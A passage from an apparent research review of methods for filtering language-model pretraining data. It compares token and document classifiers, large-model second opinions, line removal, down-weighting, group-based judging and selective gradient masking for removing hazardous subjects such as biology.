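| The same design at 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same design at 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The backward-reading model helps because the words after "virus" can show whether it refers to a computer virus. If each model in the final pair has 224 million parameters, the pair is no smaller in total than ModernBERT. The first pair is a fairer comparison. It has 122 million parameters in total, less than a third of ModernBERT's size, and still clearly beats it. Among classifiers of the same design, larger ones did better, and the researchers report that classifiers with higher F1 scores were also more effective filters.

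One experiment tested how well a classifier can learn from poor labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token took the label of its document or sentence. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse than those trained on precise ones, though the gap in filtering grew with the size of the language model.

In another experiment, classifiers built on the 224-million-parameter model were trained on labels from a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model. The larger token classifier outperformed its small teacher, an example of weak-to-strong generalization in the filter itself. The larger document classifier did consistently worse than its teacher, possibly because each document supplies thousands of token labels but only one document label, which gives the document classifier far fewer chances to average out its teacher's mistakes.

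A developer can therefore start from imperfect token labels but still needs a source for them, and the developer of the most capable model has no stronger labeller to supply them. Rathi and Radford ask how much compute a labeller needs, relative to the model it labels for, before its labels are reliable, but nobody has measured this.

Whether a stronger classifier does better probably depends on the subject. Recognising that a page is about medicine takes much less ability than practising medicine, so an older model could keep labelling medical text for a long time. A stronger classifier matters more for text whose danger only an expert would notice, such as a harmless-looking result that overcomes a known obstacle to making a weapon.

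### Alternatives to deleting whole documents

Developers have several other ways to deal with an unreliable classifier, and each helps with different errors. A blind spot is a kind of text the classifier consistently misjudges.

| Method | What happens | Wrongly removed text | Wrongly kept text | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | A larger model judges doubtful documents | Less, if it judges well | Less, but only near the threshold | Untouched |
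| Line or token removal | The filter deletes only the flagged parts | Less | Less | Untouched |
| Down-weighting | The model trains less on low-scoring text | Less | More | Softened for quality filters, untouched for hazard filters |
| Judging groups | A large model grades samples of similar documents | Less, if groups are uniform | Rare cases slip through | Reduced for common kinds of text |
| Gradient masking | Suspect text trains a removable part of the model | Still mostly lost | Teaches the model much less | Possibly reduced |

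**A second opinion.** Sending only doubtful documents to a large model is fairly cheap. If a classifier with *C*₁ parameters scans everything and passes a share *q* to a model with *C*₂ parameters, the cost relative to training a model of *P* parameters is about:

(*C*₁ + *qC*₂) / (3*P*)

Filtering with a 400-million-parameter encoder that passes 1% of documents to a 70-billion-parameter judge takes 5.3% as much compute as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the judge read every document, filtering would take 340%. For a model with 690 billion active parameters, the two-stage filter takes only about 0.05%.

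Price is therefore a poor reason for a leading developer to avoid a second opinion. But the Anthropic result shows that the developer first has to check that the judge works on real web pages. The judge also scores none of the documents that the small classifier scored with confidence, which include everything in a blind spot. A developer could send it a random sample of those documents, which would reveal some blind spots but not correct them across the corpus.

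**Removing lines or tokens.** A filter can delete only the bad parts of a document. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents and let it name the kinds of poor text it found. After some manual correction, 86% of the lines counted as clean. They then trained classifiers on the labels, and the base and large versions of the same encoder both scored an F1 of 0.81.

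Henriksson and colleagues used the classifier to remove 8% or 25% of a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Small GPT-2 models trained on either filtered version matched the best HellaSwag score of models trained on the unfiltered sample, with 32% fewer training steps. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the models had only 124 million parameters, scored around 31% where guessing gives 25%, and were tested on no other benchmark. Henriksson and colleagues also did not compare their filter with removing the same number of lines at random.

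Filtering line by line doesn't remove the teacher's preferences. GPT-4o mini sometimes marked mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic, and its 50 most common labels for poor text included "informal language", "personal opinion" and "emotional content". A line filter that follows such labels would keep a forum post but delete its informal, personal and emotional lines. The classifier also marked as clean 39% of the lines labelled offensive, so it would be a poor filter for hazardous text.

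Token filtering applies the same idea to hazardous content. Rathi and Radford's comparison with document filtering showed that it can reduce both kinds of error, but it requires token labels and leaves gaps in the remaining text. If the token classifier misses a hazardous passage, the whole passage stays in the training data.

**Training less on low-scoring text.** A developer can include low-scoring documents at a reduced rate, much as GPT-3's partly random filter did. The filter in the earlier example keeps 2% of forum advice and 10% of everything else, which cuts the forums' share of the corpus from 1% to 0.2%. If the developer adds back a random 5% of the rejected documents, retention rises to 6.9% for the forums and 14.5% for the rest, and the forums' share rises to about 0.5%. The corpus would also include some of any kind of text that the filter had rejected completely. But nearly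 a third of the corpus would be text that the filter had rejected, and some of that is spam.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the extra text does. Mohri and colleagues, whose larger models did better without filtering, note that someone could write text that does real damage, such as false statements that look exactly like good writing, but they found little of it in Common Crawl. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested a method that draws documents at random but favors those that more closely resemble the target. It raised average accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for their own strict selection, so softer selection can keep much of the benefit.

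Down-weighting makes little sense for a hazard filter, since a capable model may need only a few documents to learn something. The same objection applies to conditional training, which keeps every document but puts a special marker before the bad ones so the model can later avoid writing like them. As Chen and colleagues note, the model still learns the harmful information, and a user may find a way to extract it.

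**Judging groups of similar documents.** Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, replaced the small classifier with a procedure for spreading a large model's judgements over a corpus. They turned each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and arranged the documents in a tree of ever smaller groups. The procedure then works down from the top:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades a random sample of 100 documents from a group.
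2. If the average grade is high enough, the whole group stays, and if it is low enough, the whole group goes.
3. If the average falls in between, the procedure splits the group and repeats the test on each part.

The large model had to grade fewer than 10% of the documents. On FineWeb's 5.85 billion documents, that could still mean more than 500 million calls.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on text from three web corpora. Filtering raised benchmark scores by 1% to 5% in relative terms. Selecting with the FineWeb-Edu classifier did worse than their method for the two smaller models and about equally well for the largest. They call this comparison inconclusive because Gemini graded the documents for their method, while Llama provided the grades for FineWeb-Edu.

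This method could rescue some of the text that a small classifier systematically rejects. If rambling repair threads form a group of their own, a large model reads 100 of them in full and can find that they are useful. The benefit depends on groups being nearly uniform. The researchers found that smaller groups were indeed more uniform, but their mathematical guarantee is loose. With 100 samples per group, 1,000 final groups and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about 32 percentage points. (In practice they used a less cautious estimate.)

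Checking documents in groups is also a poor way to find rare hazards. If one document in 1,000 in a group is dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain no dangerous documents 90% of the time, and the whole group will then pass.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues proposed a method called selective gradient masking, which keeps suspect text in the training run and controls where the model stores what it learns. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their Wikipedia experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in each layer's feed-forward network. Training then depends on the label:

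- When a document belongs to the forget domain, training changes only the reserved parameters.
- When a document clearly belongs to the retain domain, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
- When the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and can change everything.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This reduces the harm from documents that the classifier missed. Once the reserved part has specialised in the forget domain, unlabelled text on the same subject mainly changes that part too, so removing the part also removes what the model learned from that text. In the experiment with Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of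 the missed text had a lasting effect, whereas all of it would have had one with deletion. The leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

For the 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers converted each result into lost compute. A figure of 95% means that an unfiltered model could do equally well with 5% of the compute:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
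|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Deleting the related subjects as well | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. Its loss on general knowledge was equivalent to a 5% cut in compute, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models gained on general knowledge because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles, so the loss from choosing masking over deletion is larger than 5%.

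With masking, the model still loses most of what it learns from harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, because it stores most of that learning in the part that the developer deletes. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied how often the classifier missed Spanish stories and how often it wrongly flagged other text. Masking kept Spanish out better than deletion did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Deletion gave better English across most of the range.

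The developer can also keep a second copy of the model, with the reserved part intact, for trusted users. In the standard version, even this full model was bad at biology, with a compute loss of 85%. A looser version reduced the compute loss to 30%, and its biology loss after deletion was still 88%.

It is less clear what happens when the classifier has a blind spot. The missed Spanish stories were a random selection, so they closely resembled the labelled ones, and the model could easily route them to the same reserved part of the network. A lecture transcript that shares few words with the labelled virology papers might change the rest of the network instead. The Wikipedia result is somewhat reassuring because the labels there contained natural errors. But biology made up 3.7% of that corpus, probably far more than any truly hazardous subject would, and a rarer subject would give the reserved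 part fewer examples to learn from.

Developers also have to use the method from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that when researchers applied the masking rule to a model that had already finished pretraining, the model scored 68.4% on questions from WMDP after they removed the reserved part. This is because the rule stops new text from changing the original parameters but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them.

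Two later papers extend the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives each sensitive subject its own small module beside a shared core, so a developer can switch subjects on for some users and off for others. The method in *DETER* combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from predicting text in the forget domain. The classifier's mistakes therefore matter more, because the model may train against a harmless document as well as never learning from it. The researchers did not test how sensitive the method is to such mistakes.

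### Filtering by effect

All of these methods require a person or program to recognise what a text is about. Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, suggest selecting documents by their effect on the model instead. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much a model's performance on a test would change if a document were left out of training. In principle, a filter based on them could catch a document that improves a dangerous ability without mentioning anything dangerous, which a topic classifier would miss.

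Neither group tried this as a hazard filter, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that many methods of this kind take too much compute to run on billions of documents. The estimate also requires a model good enough at the dangerous task for the effect to show, and a test that covers the task. If the test leaves out a technique, the estimate gives no basis for removing the documents that teach it.
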